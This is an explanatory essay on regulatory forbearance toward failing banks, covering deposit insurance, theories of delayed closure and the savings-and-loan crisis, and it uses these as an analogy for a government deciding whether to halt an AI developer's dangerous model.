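# Regulatory forbearance toward systemically important banks as an analogy for AI oversight

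## What is regulatory forbearance, and how does it resemble a decision to halt an AI developer?

Regulatory forbearance is a supervisor's decision to withhold or delay a sanction or closure that the rules or the facts call for. The term comes from banking, where a supervisor is the public body that examines banks and can order them to change or close. In the 1980s, American supervisors let many failing banks and savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Critics blamed the supervisors for letting the losses grow. Supervisors answered that closing a bank also destroys value and may frighten other banks' customers. The two sides disagree most about systemically important banks, whose failure or closure would seriously harm the wider economy.

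Governments may face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. A few leading AI developers train the most capable models, which many businesses and public agencies now rely on. If one of those models proved dangerous, a government could wait, or it could order a halt, which would temporarily or permanently stop the developer from training, using or offering the model. To judge whether that government would face the same pressures to wait as bank supervisors do, one first has to understand what closing a bank involves, starting with its balance sheet.

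### How a bank fails

A bank borrows from depositors, who can withdraw their money at any time, and lends to households and firms, which repay over years. Here is a simplified bank in three conditions.

| | Sound | After $15 of bad loans | After depositors withdraw $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Loans | $90 | $75 | $27.50 |
| Deposits (owed) | $90 | $90 | $30 |
| Capital | $10 | −$5 | −$2.50 |

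Capital is a bank's assets minus its debts. It belongs to the owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The sound bank can lose $10 on its loans and still repay everyone. In the middle column, the bank has lost $15, so it owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Insolvency can go unnoticed for a long time, because the bank still has cash on hand and few depositors want their money on any given day.

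The right-hand column begins with a shortage of cash. Every borrower can repay, but depositors want $60 and the bank has only $10. It must sell loans quickly, and buyers, who know less about the borrowers than the bank does, pay 80 cents on the dollar. To raise $50 the bank gives up $62.50 of loans, and the loss wipes out its capital. If all the depositors came at once, the bank could raise only $82 of the $90 it owes. The first depositors in line would be paid in full, leaving nothing for the last $8 of claims. Arthur Murton (1989) concluded in the FDIC's *Banking Review* that a depositor who merely suspects that others will run has good reason to run too, even if the bank is sound.

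Deposit insurance removes insured depositors' reason to run, but also their reason to care what the bank does with their money. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) generally covers each depositor up to $250,000 per bank and type of account. Murton showed the effect with a bank that holds $90 of deposits and must choose between two portfolios. The safe one returns $100 for certain, and the risky one returns $120 or $80 with equal odds, so both average $100. With the safe portfolio, the owners keep $10. With the risky one, they keep $30 or nothing, an average of $15, and the insurer covers a $10 shortfall half the time, at an average cost of $5. The owners' extra $5 comes from the insurer. Insured depositors have no reason to demand a higher interest rate for that risk, as uninsured depositors would. Somebody else has to watch the bank, and much of that work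 falls to the supervisor.

### Who closes a bank, and what happens then

The agency that chartered a bank usually closes it. For national banks this is a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and for the rest it is a state agency. The FDIC then normally becomes receiver, taking over the failed bank and selling it or winding it up. Since 1991 the FDIC has also been able to appoint itself receiver. According to the FDIC's *Resolutions Handbook* (2025), it may do so when a bank's capital is critically low and the bank has no adequate plan to restore it. It may also do so, even if the bank is solvent, when the bank operates in an unsafe or unsound manner, conceals its records or willfully violates an order to stop a practice.

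Preparation takes up to about 90 days when the bank is short of capital, and far less in a run. FDIC staff examine the books, quietly invite healthy banks to bid, and must choose the outcome that costs the insurance fund least. Most often a healthy bank takes over the deposits. The FDIC can also pay insured depositors directly or set up a temporary "bridge" bank. The receiver uses what it recovers to pay its own expenses and creditors with collateral first, then depositors (with the FDIC standing in for those it has already paid), then other creditors, and finally shareholders. Courts can review the receiver's decisions only in limited circumstances.

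Supervisors often close banks. The FDIC counts 489 bank failures from 2008 through 2013. Very large closures are much rarer. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) notes that three of the four largest in U.S. history by nominal assets came within weeks of one another in the spring of 2023, those of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. Even after these closures, the FDIC kept operating the parts of the banks it had retained until it could wind them down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*.

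### The forms forbearance takes

Forbearance got its bad reputation from delayed closure, in which regulators let an insolvent bank stay open. In a milder form, they let a weak bank operate with less capital than the rules require. The FDIC opened such a program in March 1986 for banks that had lent heavily to farmers and energy companies, and by the end of 1988 it had approved 181 of 312 applications. It withdrew the policy in May 1996, in *Capital Forbearance; Rescission of Policy Statement* (1996).

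Relaxed accounting rules achieve the same result by changing how a bank's condition is measured. In 1987 Congress allowed small farm banks to spread their losses on agricultural loans over several years instead of reporting them at once. This did not make the banks healthier. The FDIC objected, preferring to record the losses and then decide openly whether to be lenient.

Other forms of forbearance are less visible. Examiners may record a fault without anyone making the bank fix it, or the supervisor may warn the bank repeatedly but never use its strongest power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Credit Suisse. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, voiced concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

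How much of this counts as forbearance is open to dispute. Dean Cobos, an FDIC official who wrote in the same 1989 issue as Murton, limited the term to restraint that a supervisor adopts as deliberate policy, excluding mere inaction or unwillingness to deal with a risky bank. His definition makes forbearance look better than its critics would allow, since much of their complaint is about unwillingness. The wider definition used here covers a supervisor who knows of a breach and chooses to let it stand, but not one who never noticed it.

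Cobos was right, though, that restraint is an ordinary tool. In the year to June 1988, the FDIC took 690 banks off its list of problem banks. Of these, 422 had recovered, 87 had merged without assistance, and the FDIC had closed or given financial assistance to the other 181. The figures come from the agency whose judgment is in question and don't show how many banks recovered because of leniency, but they are enough to show that a supervisor who closed every troubled bank immediately would close many that could have survived. Economists had long trusted supervisors to recognize which banks could survive and to act in time. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Economic Commentary* (1992), Edward Kane was the first to challenge that belief, arguing that supervisors have interests of their own.

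### Banks and AI developers side by side

| Banking | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Public body able to order a halt |
| Failing or reckless bank | Developer with a dangerous model |
| Examination findings, capital ratios | Safety tests, incident reports |
| Closure, or an order to stop an activity | Halt |
| Contagion: harm spreads to other banks and borrowers | Loss of a service on which others depend |
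| Relaxed accounting | A loosened test or danger threshold |
| Forbearance | Leaving a model in use when rules or evidence call for a halt |

Published work supports parts of this table. The entry on lost service follows a proposal by New Consensus, which likens the disorderly failure of a major AI or computing provider to a bank collapse that cuts off credit. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare bank supervisors with the outside evaluators of AI companies. The last two rows are inference.

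The second row covers two situations that people often confuse. An insolvent bank has already lost the money, while a reckless bank may be solvent and very profitable as it takes risks that could later ruin it or hurt others. A developer with a dangerous model is much more like the reckless bank. It may have growing sales and eager investors, and the danger is what the model can do to outsiders. The nearest legal parallel is therefore the FDIC's power to close a bank for unsafe practices, rather than the routine closure of one that has run out of capital.

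Insolvency is easier for a supervisor to act on than recklessness. It is in principle an accounting fact, even though loans can be hard to value, and American law generally requires a bank to be closed within 90 days once its tangible capital falls to 2 percent of its assets. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, concedes that AI has no equivalent, because there is no balance sheet of capabilities to audit and no market in which trading partners keep repricing a developer's risk. An AI regulator would have to act on a forecast. Events might not force it to act, as a run on a weak bank eventually forces a bank supervisor to. A profitable developer can keep operating, and more customers may come to depend on it each month.

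Closing a bank and halting an AI model also affect customers differently. When the FDIC sells a failed bank, the shareholders usually lose their investment and the depositors keep their accounts at the acquiring bank. After a halt, the owners could keep their company while the customers lose the model. Selling to a healthier rival, as a receiver usually does with a failed bank, would not help, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous under a new owner. Halting a single model is closer to the lesser orders that Rosenbacke and colleagues list among a bank supervisor's powers, such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An order to stop all of a developer's work would be closer to closing a bank.

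### Who has made the comparison, and why

Most writers who have compared AI developers to large banks worried about a developer's collapse rather than a reluctance to halt one. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, asked in 2024 who would pay if an AI company collapsed. His article, The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?*, also ran that October in West Hawaii Today as *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario*. In it, he recalls a bank that grew fast from the mid-1970s, took on risks that regulators missed, and then needed billions in public support. Frazier feared that the public would have to save AI companies in the same way, and proposed stricter testing before release, fallback procedures for public services, and more competition. Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, has since raised the same question, according to The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking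 whether AI is becoming ‘too big…’*.

Others wanted to borrow from bank regulation. A law review article, *Systemically Important Technology*, proposed a council to designate important technology firms, much as American regulators designate financial ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that an AI company's obligations might grow with its importance, as they do under the international rules for the largest banks. Those rules sort banks into five tiers with rising capital requirements and keep the top tier empty as a deterrent. Mehta went furthest in July 2026, matching six parts of Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis, with controls on AI. Mehta also proposed a class of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" that would face the strictest controls.

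Other works examine supervision itself and come closer to the question of forbearance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites financial services as a precedent for regulating the companies that build AI rather than particular models or uses. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes letting AI supervisors delay a release or revoke a license, and warns that they may become too deferential to the industry. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills, finds finance a more useful model than nuclear power and treats leniency as the main danger when supervisors have wide discretion and work in secret. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, also cited bank supervision as a model when it promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor and that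 the supervisor can give orders, whereas Anthropic's evaluators could report but not stop anything. All of these works are mainly about designing oversight, so applying the causes of delay in banking to a government's decision on a halt is a further inference.

The analogy also requires distinguishing a rescue from a refusal to halt. In a rescue, the government spends or guarantees money to keep alive a firm that would otherwise collapse. When it declines to order a halt, it spends nothing and may announce nothing, and the firm may be the strongest in its field. In banking, the two overlap. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Easing Capital, Reviving Risk* summarizes Kane's view that "too big to fail" is a policy choice sustained by implicit subsidies and forbearance. An insolvent bank can stay open because insured depositors keep lending to it on the government's credit, so leaving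 it open is already a kind of rescue. An AI developer has no insured depositors. Its customers and investors fund its operations, and a government need not put up any money to leave a dangerous model running. More capital, the usual remedy for bailouts, would not make the model safer.

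## Why would a supervisor leave a failing bank open?

The owners of an insolvent bank have already lost their investment and get nothing if the supervisor closes the bank, so they will take almost any chance of profit, however poor. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Such gambling makes waiting expensive, so explanations of forbearance have to account for why supervisors wait anyway.

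### The owners' gamble

Suppose a bank has assets worth $98 and owes $100 to insured depositors. If the supervisor closes it today, the insurer sells the assets, pays the depositors and loses $2. If the bank stays open, its managers can put everything into a project that pays $110 with probability 0.4 and $80 with probability 0.6.

| | Close now | Gamble succeeds (40%) | Gamble fails (60%) | Average with the gamble |
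|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $98 | $110 | $80 | $92 |
| Owners receive | $0 | $10 | $0 | $4 |
| Insurer loses | $2 | $0 | $20 | $12 |

The project loses $6 on average, but the owners gain $4 from it. The insurer's expected loss rises by $10, from $2 to $12. Of that $10, the owners get $4 and nobody gets the other $6.

Owners with money at stake would refuse the same project. If the bank owed only $80, they would have $18 of capital to lose. The project would leave them with either $30 or nothing, an average of $12.

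Since insured depositors do not mind the risk, a failing bank can attract more of them by offering higher interest rates. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, argue that insolvent savings institutions did this in the 1980s and reduced the profits of healthy competitors insured by the same fund. But Kane and Yu also describe research by Benston and Carhill, who found that many troubled savings institutions avoided excessive risks.

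### The supervisor's calculation

Closing the bank produces a visible loss today, and the supervisor will certainly get some of the blame. Waiting may produce no loss, and if it does produce one, a successor may have to explain it.

Let B be the blame for closing the bank now and D the blame if it fails later. Let s be the chance that the present supervisor will still have to answer for it. The gamble fails 60 percent of the time, so a supervisor who cares only about blame will wait if

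0.6 × s × D < B.

The supervisor's choice depends largely on whether people blame supervisors more for larger losses. If blame were proportional to the loss, D would be ten times B, because the insurer loses $20 instead of $2. The supervisor would then wait only if s were below one in six. If every bank failure brought the same blame regardless of the loss, D would equal B, and the supervisor would wait even when certain to be in office at the end.

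The public's calculation is different. Closing a bank can do harm beyond the insurer's loss, for example to borrowers who cannot quickly find another lender. If that harm is H, closing now costs the public H, while waiting costs the $6 that the gamble wastes plus a 60 percent chance of suffering H later. Waiting is better for the public only if 6 + 0.6H is less than H, which means H must exceed $15. When H is smaller than that and the blame condition holds, the supervisor gains by waiting and the public loses.

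Demirgüç-Kunt (1991), in *Principal-Agent Problems in Commercial-Bank Failure Decisions*, worked out a fuller version in which the supervisor faces the choice again each period. A faithful supervisor, who wants only to protect the insurance fund, closes the bank when the net cost of waiting is positive:

net cost of waiting = (G₁ + M + ½P) / (1 + r) − (G₀ + P)

G₀ is the insurer's liability for the bank today, and G₁ is the liability it expects next period. M is the cost of monitoring the bank for another period, P is the administrative cost of closing it, and r is the interest rate. The ½ is the chance that the supervisor will have to close the bank next period anyway. Uncertainty adds most to the expected liability when a bank is close to the line between solvency and insolvency. Unfortunately, this is also where the bank can most easily dispute the supervisor's figures.

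For a supervisor with a career to protect, Demirgüç-Kunt also subtracts the personal cost of ordering the closure from the net cost of waiting. If that personal cost is high enough, the net cost is negative for any bank, and the supervisor never closes it. An official deciding whether to halt an AI model might also face a career cost, since such costs aren't unique to banking.

### Officials who protect themselves

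Edward Kane drew on public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to the decisions of politicians and officials, to explain why closing a failing bank can hurt a supervisor's career. In Demirgüç-Kunt's summary of his argument, senior supervisors earn less than they could in private business. They are rewarded partly by the prestige of the office and partly by a better-paid job afterwards, often in the industry they supervised. Both depend on finishing their term without a scandal and without making enemies among the banks. Government budgets also make it easier to wait, because they record the money spent on closing a bank but not the growing liability from leaving it open. The politicians who write those budgets would share the blame if the losses came out.

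Kane therefore expected officials to hide losses as well as tolerate them. Kane and Yu argue that lenient accounting spared the savings-and-loan insurer from recording what it already owed and so protected the reputations of its top officials. In Kane's view, replacing the insurer did not remove the problem. Kane (1990), in *Principal-Agent Problems in S&L Salvage*, argued that the new agency created to sell off the failed institutions worked under constraints that slowed it and raised its costs. On this account, forbearance ends when it stops serving the officials, perhaps because the losses have become too large to hide. But officials who honestly expect banks to recover can cause the same delay and the same losses, so large losses do not show that officials were protecting themselves.

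Officials may hide losses even if they have no hope of a job in banking. Agur (2021), in *Politically Robust Financial Regulation*, models a government that worries only about a badly informed public. Taxpayers back deposit insurance, so they punish the government when they learn that a bank is insolvent. But they cannot see the insolvency themselves, so the government can let the bank keep valuing its assets at their original cost. This gives the bank time to gamble and perhaps recover before the public finds out. In this model, the public's power to punish officials causes the forbearance. Agur concludes that the public needs better information, or that supervisors need more protection from political pressure.

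In Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor's 1993 model, described in *The Economics of Bank Regulation* (Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor, 1995), a supervisor keeps a bank open too long to protect the supervisor's own reputation. A bank with fully insured deposits chooses its investments in each of two periods. The supervisor can check the first choice and demand a safer one, and can later close the bank if its capital is too low. It would be best for society to close the bank once it has so little capital that it would choose a wasteful gamble in the second period. But the supervisor wants to be known as a good monitor, and closing the bank suggests that the monitoring failed, so the supervisor lets the bank continue with less capital than is best for society. The bank expects this and takes more risk from the beginning.

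Kane's officials want something from the industry, whereas a wish to look competent is enough to make this supervisor leave a failing bank open. Supervisors have more ways to deal with a troubled bank than they had in 1993, but Boot and Thakor (2014), in *Bank regulation and banking stability*, think this makes the conflict with taxpayers more complicated to control.

### Supervisors who want the best for the public

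A supervisor with no selfish motive may also worry about their reputation, because depositors rely on it. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, consider a supervisor who licenses banks and wants to maximize total economic output. Depositors have no insurance and cannot judge banks themselves, so their trust in a bank depends on their trust in the supervisor. When the supervisor closes a bank as unsound, depositors learn that the supervisor licensed a bad bank and begin to doubt the others.

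Suppose, for example, that depositors think there is a 60 percent chance their supervisor is good at choosing banks. A good supervisor's banks are sound 80 percent of the time, and a poor one's are sound 50 percent of the time. After licensing, a good supervisor detects 50 percent of the unsound banks and a poor one detects 40 percent. The chance that the supervisor is good, licenses an unsound bank and then detects it is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6 percent. For a poor supervisor, the chance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8 percent. When depositors see a closure, they should therefore lower their estimate that the supervisor is good from 60 percent to 6/14, or about 43 percent. If they won't use a bank when that estimate is below 50 percent, the next bank gets no deposits, although nothing about that bank has changed.

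Depositors may abandon banks that are still useful to society, because they receive only part of what a bank's lending produces. Suppose that leaving an unsound bank open wastes $5, but closing it would make depositors abandon a second bank, at a loss to society of $8. The supervisor does better to leave the first bank open quietly. In some cases, however, depositors would also lose faith if the first bank later failed. Waiting then saves the second bank only if the first one happens to survive. If the chance of that is one half, the expected benefit falls to $4, below the $5 wasted, and the supervisor should close the first bank. Morrison and White point out that a supervisor who waits in such a case is also gambling for resurrection.

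Morrison and White find that this reason for forbearance applies only to supervisors with middling reputations. Depositors will go on trusting a very good supervisor after a closure, and a very bad one licenses so many unsound banks that society gains nothing from keeping the system going. The forbearance must also be secret, since depositors who learn of the bad bank will lose confidence whether or not it stays open. Morrison and White cite Britain's Northern Rock, which suffered a run after the Bank of England publicly announced support, while HBOS and RBS received secret loans and had no such run. This fits their theory, but a comparison of three banks that differed in other ways cannot confirm it. Their argument also assumes that people can trust the supervisor to use secrecy for the public's benefit, which Kane would not accept.

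Even a supervisor with an unquestioned reputation may find it hard to carry out a threat. Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, assume that closing a bank deprives society of its services for a time. Before the bank chooses its investments, the supervisor wants to threaten closure because the threat discourages risk. Once the bank has taken the risk, closing it can no longer prevent that, so the supervisor weighs only the cost of closing against what the bank may do next. This is time inconsistency, where carrying out a threat is no longer the best choice even though making it was.

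In the earlier example, a supervisor who counted everyone's gains and losses would leave the bank open if H were $20, and the bank could predict this. As Bhattacharya and colleagues report, Mailath and Mester found no simple rule by which such a supervisor closes every insolvent bank and leaves every solvent one open. The decision also depends on whether the supervisor counts everyone's losses or only the insurer's.

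In the fifth account, by Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer (2007), the cost of closing a bank can depend on how many other banks are in trouble. Kasa and Spiegel explain the reasoning in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*. The cheapest way to deal with a failed bank is usually to sell it to a healthy one. When many banks fail together, few healthy ones are left to buy them and liquidation costs more, so the supervisor has better reason to keep some of them going. Acharya and Yorulmazer call this "too many to fail". A small bank that the supervisor would close in an ordinary year may therefore be kept open in a crisis.

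### What banks do when they expect leniency

These accounts matter more because banks can anticipate forbearance. Bankers can see a supervisor's difficulties as well as economists can, and they can prepare for them.

A weak bank may ignore an order to raise capital. New capital makes the bank's debts safer, so part of what shareholders put in benefits creditors, and shareholders would rather not pay if they think the supervisor will let the matter drop. In *Bank Capital Forbearance*, Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2019) study a supervisor who orders a group of damaged banks to raise capital and can then take over those that refuse, restoring their capital with public money. Each takeover costs money and causes political damage. Each weak bank left alone increases the danger of a crisis, and each additional one increases it by more.

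Suppose there are 100 damaged banks, and the supervisor will leave ten of them weak before the danger from one more outweighs the cost of taking it over. If a takeover costs the owners twice as much as raising the capital themselves, they will refuse to raise it when the chance of a takeover is below one half. The outcome is stable when 20 banks refuse, because the supervisor then takes over ten and leaves the other ten open, so each faces a one-half chance of a takeover.

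Now suppose takeovers become more expensive, so the supervisor will tolerate 20 weak banks instead of 10. Then 40 banks refuse, and the supervisor takes over 20 and leaves 20 alone. The supervisor has become more reluctant to intervene, yet intervenes twice as often and still leaves more weak banks alone. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how tough a supervisor is.

Matters can get worse if the supervisor can carry out only a limited number of takeovers. If the limit is 20 in the earlier example, where the supervisor tolerates ten weak banks, the outcome in which 20 banks refuse is still possible. But if owners expect more than 40 banks to refuse, each faces less than an even chance of a takeover and does better by refusing too. All 100 may then refuse, and the supervisor can take over only 20. This can happen without any change in the banks' finances if owners come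 to expect one another to refuse.

Banks may also choose investments that make them more likely to fail together. Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and the supervisor closes a bank that fails alone but rescues both if they fail at once. If they lend to unrelated industries, a bank that fails has only a 10 percent chance of being rescued, because the other bank must fail too. If they make identical loans, they fail together and are always rescued. This gives the owners more protection but raises the chance of a double failure from 1 percent to 10 percent. Martynova and colleagues credit Acharya and Yorulmazer with identifying this incentive for banks to make their investments more alike to improve their chance of a bailout.

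Kasa and Spiegel doubt that competing banks could coordinate in this way, and they note that changing a loan portfolio can be costly. The objection has some force, but banks do not need an agreement if each one benefits from copying the others. They may also copy one another for ordinary commercial reasons, so similar loans alone do not show that banks were counting on a rescue.

### When waiting is the better choice

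Unlike in the cases discussed so far, the supervisor often doesn't know the bank's condition, and a closure is hard to undo once the receiver has sold the bank. Waiting for better information can therefore have some value, even for a supervisor with no career or reputation to protect.

Suppose the $98 of assets that the bank in the earlier example held against $100 of deposits is only an average. A large borrower is awaiting a court ruling next month, after which the assets will be worth either $108 or $88, with equal odds. Closing the bank, now or later, would do $6 of harm to its customers. If the supervisor waits for the ruling, there is a 50% chance that the bank will be solvent and can stay open, so the expected harm falls to $3. Waiting is therefore worth $3 to society, minus any harm that occurs in the meantime.

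The insurer would still prefer to close the bank at once, because closing now costs it $2 and waiting costs it an average of $6. If it waits, it loses nothing if the assets turn out to be worth $108 and $12 if they are worth $88, while the owners receive any gain. This helps to explain why economists have disagreed about whether forbearance is ever right. Bhattacharya and colleagues contrast Acharya and Dreyfus (1989), who minimized the insurer's costs and found forbearance always wrong, with Fries, Mella-Barral and Perraudin (1994), who allowed for bankruptcy costs and new capital from shareholders and found it sometimes right.

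The case for waiting in this example is fragile because it assumes that the bank keeps the same assets for a month. If the managers use that month to take the gamble described earlier, they lose $6 on average, twice what the information is worth. A supervisor who waits for news therefore has to stop the bank from taking new risks in the meantime. The supervisor also has to specify what news is coming and when, because "conditions may improve" is true of every failing bank and so doesn't justify keeping a particular one open.

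Leniency in a recession can also be sensible because a bank's losses may not be its managers' fault. Kasa and Spiegel assume that a bank's condition reflects its managers' effort, shocks that hit all banks, and its own luck, and that the supervisor sees only the combined result. If the average bank's assets are $5 below its debts and one bank's are $6 below, that bank has probably suffered from the same recession as the rest. If a bank is $1 short while the average bank's assets are $8 above its debts, the shortfall is more likely to come from poor management or the bank's own bad luck. Kasa and Spiegel show that closing banks that fall far enough below the average can produce the same effort from managers as a fixed standard, at a lower expected cost to taxpayers. Under such a rule, the supervisor would be more lenient in bad times and stricter in good times.

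Time inconsistency works in the opposite direction here. The supervisor promises to leave unlucky banks open in a recession because doing so rewards effort. When the recession comes, the supervisor wants to break the promise and close the banks before they can gamble.

A supervisor who promises to act early to prevent a run can also cause one by frightening uninsured depositors. Schilling's *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* studies a supervisor who announces how many withdrawals a bank may suffer before the authorities step in. If the supervisor lowers that number, depositors may run more often because they want to get their money out first.

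### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these accounts predict that some failing banks will stay open, so finding one that did is little help in deciding which account is right. Their predictions differ on when it will happen. Morrison and White suggest a test like the one in the fifth row below. The other tests are inferences from each account's assumptions.

| Reason for waiting | Forbearance should be most common when | Evidence against it |
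|---|---|---|
| Protecting careers | Officials expect to leave soon or to work in the industry | Officials with nothing to gain wait just as long |
| Reputation for monitoring | The official who monitored the bank also decides on closure | A newcomer, free of blame for the bank, waits just as long |
| Threats too costly to carry out | Other lenders cannot easily replace the bank | Supervisors spare banks whose customers could easily move |
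| Too many failures | Many banks are failing and few can buy them | Leniency continues when buyers are plentiful |
| Doubts about other licensed banks | The supervisor's reputation is middling and secrecy is possible | Closures cause no extra withdrawals from banks with the same supervisor |
| Waiting for information | Important news is due and the bank cannot take new risks | The bank stays open after the bad news arrives |

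Some patterns fit more than one row. Leniency during a banking crisis could mean that there are too few buyers, but a supervisor who judges banks against the average would be lenient then too. The two explanations differ in good years, when a supervisor using the average would be unusually strict with banks that lagged behind a healthy industry, and one worried about finding buyers would have no reason to be. Officials might also hide more losses in a crisis to protect their careers, so the timing alone would not rule out Kane's explanation.

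Secrecy is similarly ambiguous, because it could protect an official's career or prevent a needless run. To help tell these motives apart, researchers could check whether a public closure leads depositors to leave other banks with the same supervisor, provided they could rule out ordinary links such as similar loans or lending between the banks. If depositors stayed, the public-spirited case for secrecy would look much weaker.

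A recovery doesn't show that the supervisor was right to wait, either. Imagine ten banks like the one in the first example, all of which gamble. On average four recover, and their supervisors can point to them as successes. The other six cost the insurer $120, while closing all ten at the start would have cost $20. A critic who looked only at the six failures would make a smaller mistake in the other direction, estimating that delay added $108 (the $120 loss minus the $12 it would have cost to close those six) when it really added $100. Kane and Yu warn about this bias in studies that leave out the institutions that recovered. Judging a supervisor's decision fairly requires following every bank that was insolvent on a given date.

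## What did delay cost in the savings-and-loan crisis?

Economists have come closest to measuring the cost of delay for the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when supervisors left hundreds of insolvent institutions open for years. Savings and loans (S&Ls), also called thrifts, took deposits from households and lent the money out as home mortgages. In 1980, about 4,000 federally insured S&Ls held $604 billion in assets. Delay caused only part of the cost of cleaning up the failures, which the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* puts at just over $160 billion, including $132 billion paid by taxpayers.

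### How rising interest rates made S&Ls insolvent

An S&L might hold $100 of thirty-year mortgages at a fixed 8 percent, funded by $95 of deposits and $5 of capital. While it pays depositors 6 percent, it earns $8 a year and pays $5.70 in interest. If it has to pay 11 percent to keep its depositors, its interest bill rises to $10.45. It then loses $2.45 a year before any other expenses, which uses up its capital in about two years.

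From the start, the S&L was worse off than its books showed. A buyer would want the new, higher rate of return and might pay only $80 for the mortgages, so an S&L that sold everything would be $15 short of what it owed. But accounting rules let it keep the loans on its books at $100, so the loss appeared there only gradually.

*The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) reports that the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills reached 16.3 percent in May 1981. S&Ls lost $8.7 billion over 1981 and 1982. Their tangible capital, which excludes assets that can't be sold separately, fell from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent in two years. At the end of 1982, 415 S&Ls with $220 billion in assets were insolvent even on their own books.

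### An insurer without money or staff

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured S&L deposits. It belonged to the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also supervised S&Ls and had long promoted their growth to encourage home ownership. A national commission later estimated that closing the 415 insolvent institutions in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the FSLIC had only $6.3 billion. It had started the decade with 34 employees, according to *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (Hundtofte, 2017), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. The FDIC, which insured commercial banks and a smaller group of savings banks, had over 3,500 employees and $11 billion, roughly what closing its own insolvent institutions would have cost.

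The Bank Board was weak in other ways. Its examiners earned $24,775 on average in 1984, about $7,700 less than the FDIC's, and S&Ls often hired the experienced ones away. The Board generally had five enforcement lawyers. The officials who could act on an examiner's findings worked for regional Home Loan Banks, which belonged to the S&Ls they supervised.

An insurer cannot close a bank if it cannot pay the depositors, and politicians chose to leave the FSLIC short of money. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public with mass closures. It urged the Bank Board to use promissory notes, which did not immediately add to the federal deficit. Many officials also believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. After the industry had lobbied hard against giving the FSLIC more money, Congress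 finally let it borrow $10.8 billion in 1987, but no more than $3.75 billion in any one year.

### How accounting changes made insolvent S&Ls compliant

The Bank Board lowered the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. It also changed what counted as capital.

Suppose an S&L has $98 of loans, cash and property on its books and owes depositors $100. Its capital is −$2 and it needs $3, so it is $5 short. The table below uses invented figures to show how each change could close the gap. In the goodwill column, a healthy S&L with $106 of assets and $100 of deposits takes over the insolvent one for $0.

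| | No relief | Certificates | Deferred loss | Goodwill (after merger) | Appraised equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets before the change | $98 | $98 | $98 | $204 | $98 |
| Added to assets | $0 | $5 | $5 | $2 | $5 |
| Deposits | $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Reported capital | −$2 | $3 | $3 | $6 | $3 |
| Required capital | $3 | $3 | $3 | $6 | $3 |

The first measure, in the autumn of 1981, let troubled S&Ls issue certificates to their deposit insurer, the FSLIC, which usually paid with promissory notes instead of cash. An S&L counted the note as an asset and the certificate as capital. This new capital depended on the FSLIC's promise to pay, but the FSLIC could not have met all its existing obligations. In 1982 Congress wrote a program of these "net-worth certificates" into law.

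The Bank Board also let S&Ls defer losses on loans they sold. An S&L that sold $25 of mortgages for $20 would normally record a $5 loss at once. Under the new rule, it could spread the loss over ten years and list the unrecorded part as an asset.

Goodwill arises when a buyer takes on more debts than assets and records the difference as an asset. In the table, the merged S&L has only $4 more in ordinary assets than it owes, and $2 of goodwill raises its reported capital to the required $6. From July 1982, buyers could take up to forty years to write off goodwill, instead of the ten previously required.

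The FDIC uses an example to show why the write-off period for goodwill mattered. A buyer takes over an insolvent institution that has a $100,000 deposit to repay and a $100,000 mortgage that the buyer values at $80,000. The buyer records the $20,000 difference as goodwill. The borrower still repays the full $100,000, so the buyer also records $20,000 of extra income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. Writing off the goodwill over the same ten years would cancel that income. Over forty years, the write-off is only $500 a year, so the buyer reports a yearly profit of $1,500. After ten years the income stops, with $15,000 of goodwill still to write off. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital.

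In November 1982, regulators also began letting S&Ls count appraised equity as capital. An S&L whose old office was on its books at $2 could have it appraised at $7 and add the $5 to its capital. The gain might be real, but the S&L could record it while still carrying its mortgages at face value, even though they had lost far more than the office had gained.

These changes limited the Bank Board's own power to act, because the Board based enforcement on the official figures. At the end of 1984, 71 S&Ls with $14.8 billion in assets were insolvent by those figures, while 695 with $360 billion in assets were insolvent by tangible capital.

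### Measuring the cost of waiting

The $135 billion difference between the $25 billion estimate for 1983 and the final bill of $160 billion overstates the cost of delay. At 10 percent interest, $25 billion borrowed in early 1983 would have grown to about $49 billion by early 1990. The final bill also covers S&Ls that were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist.

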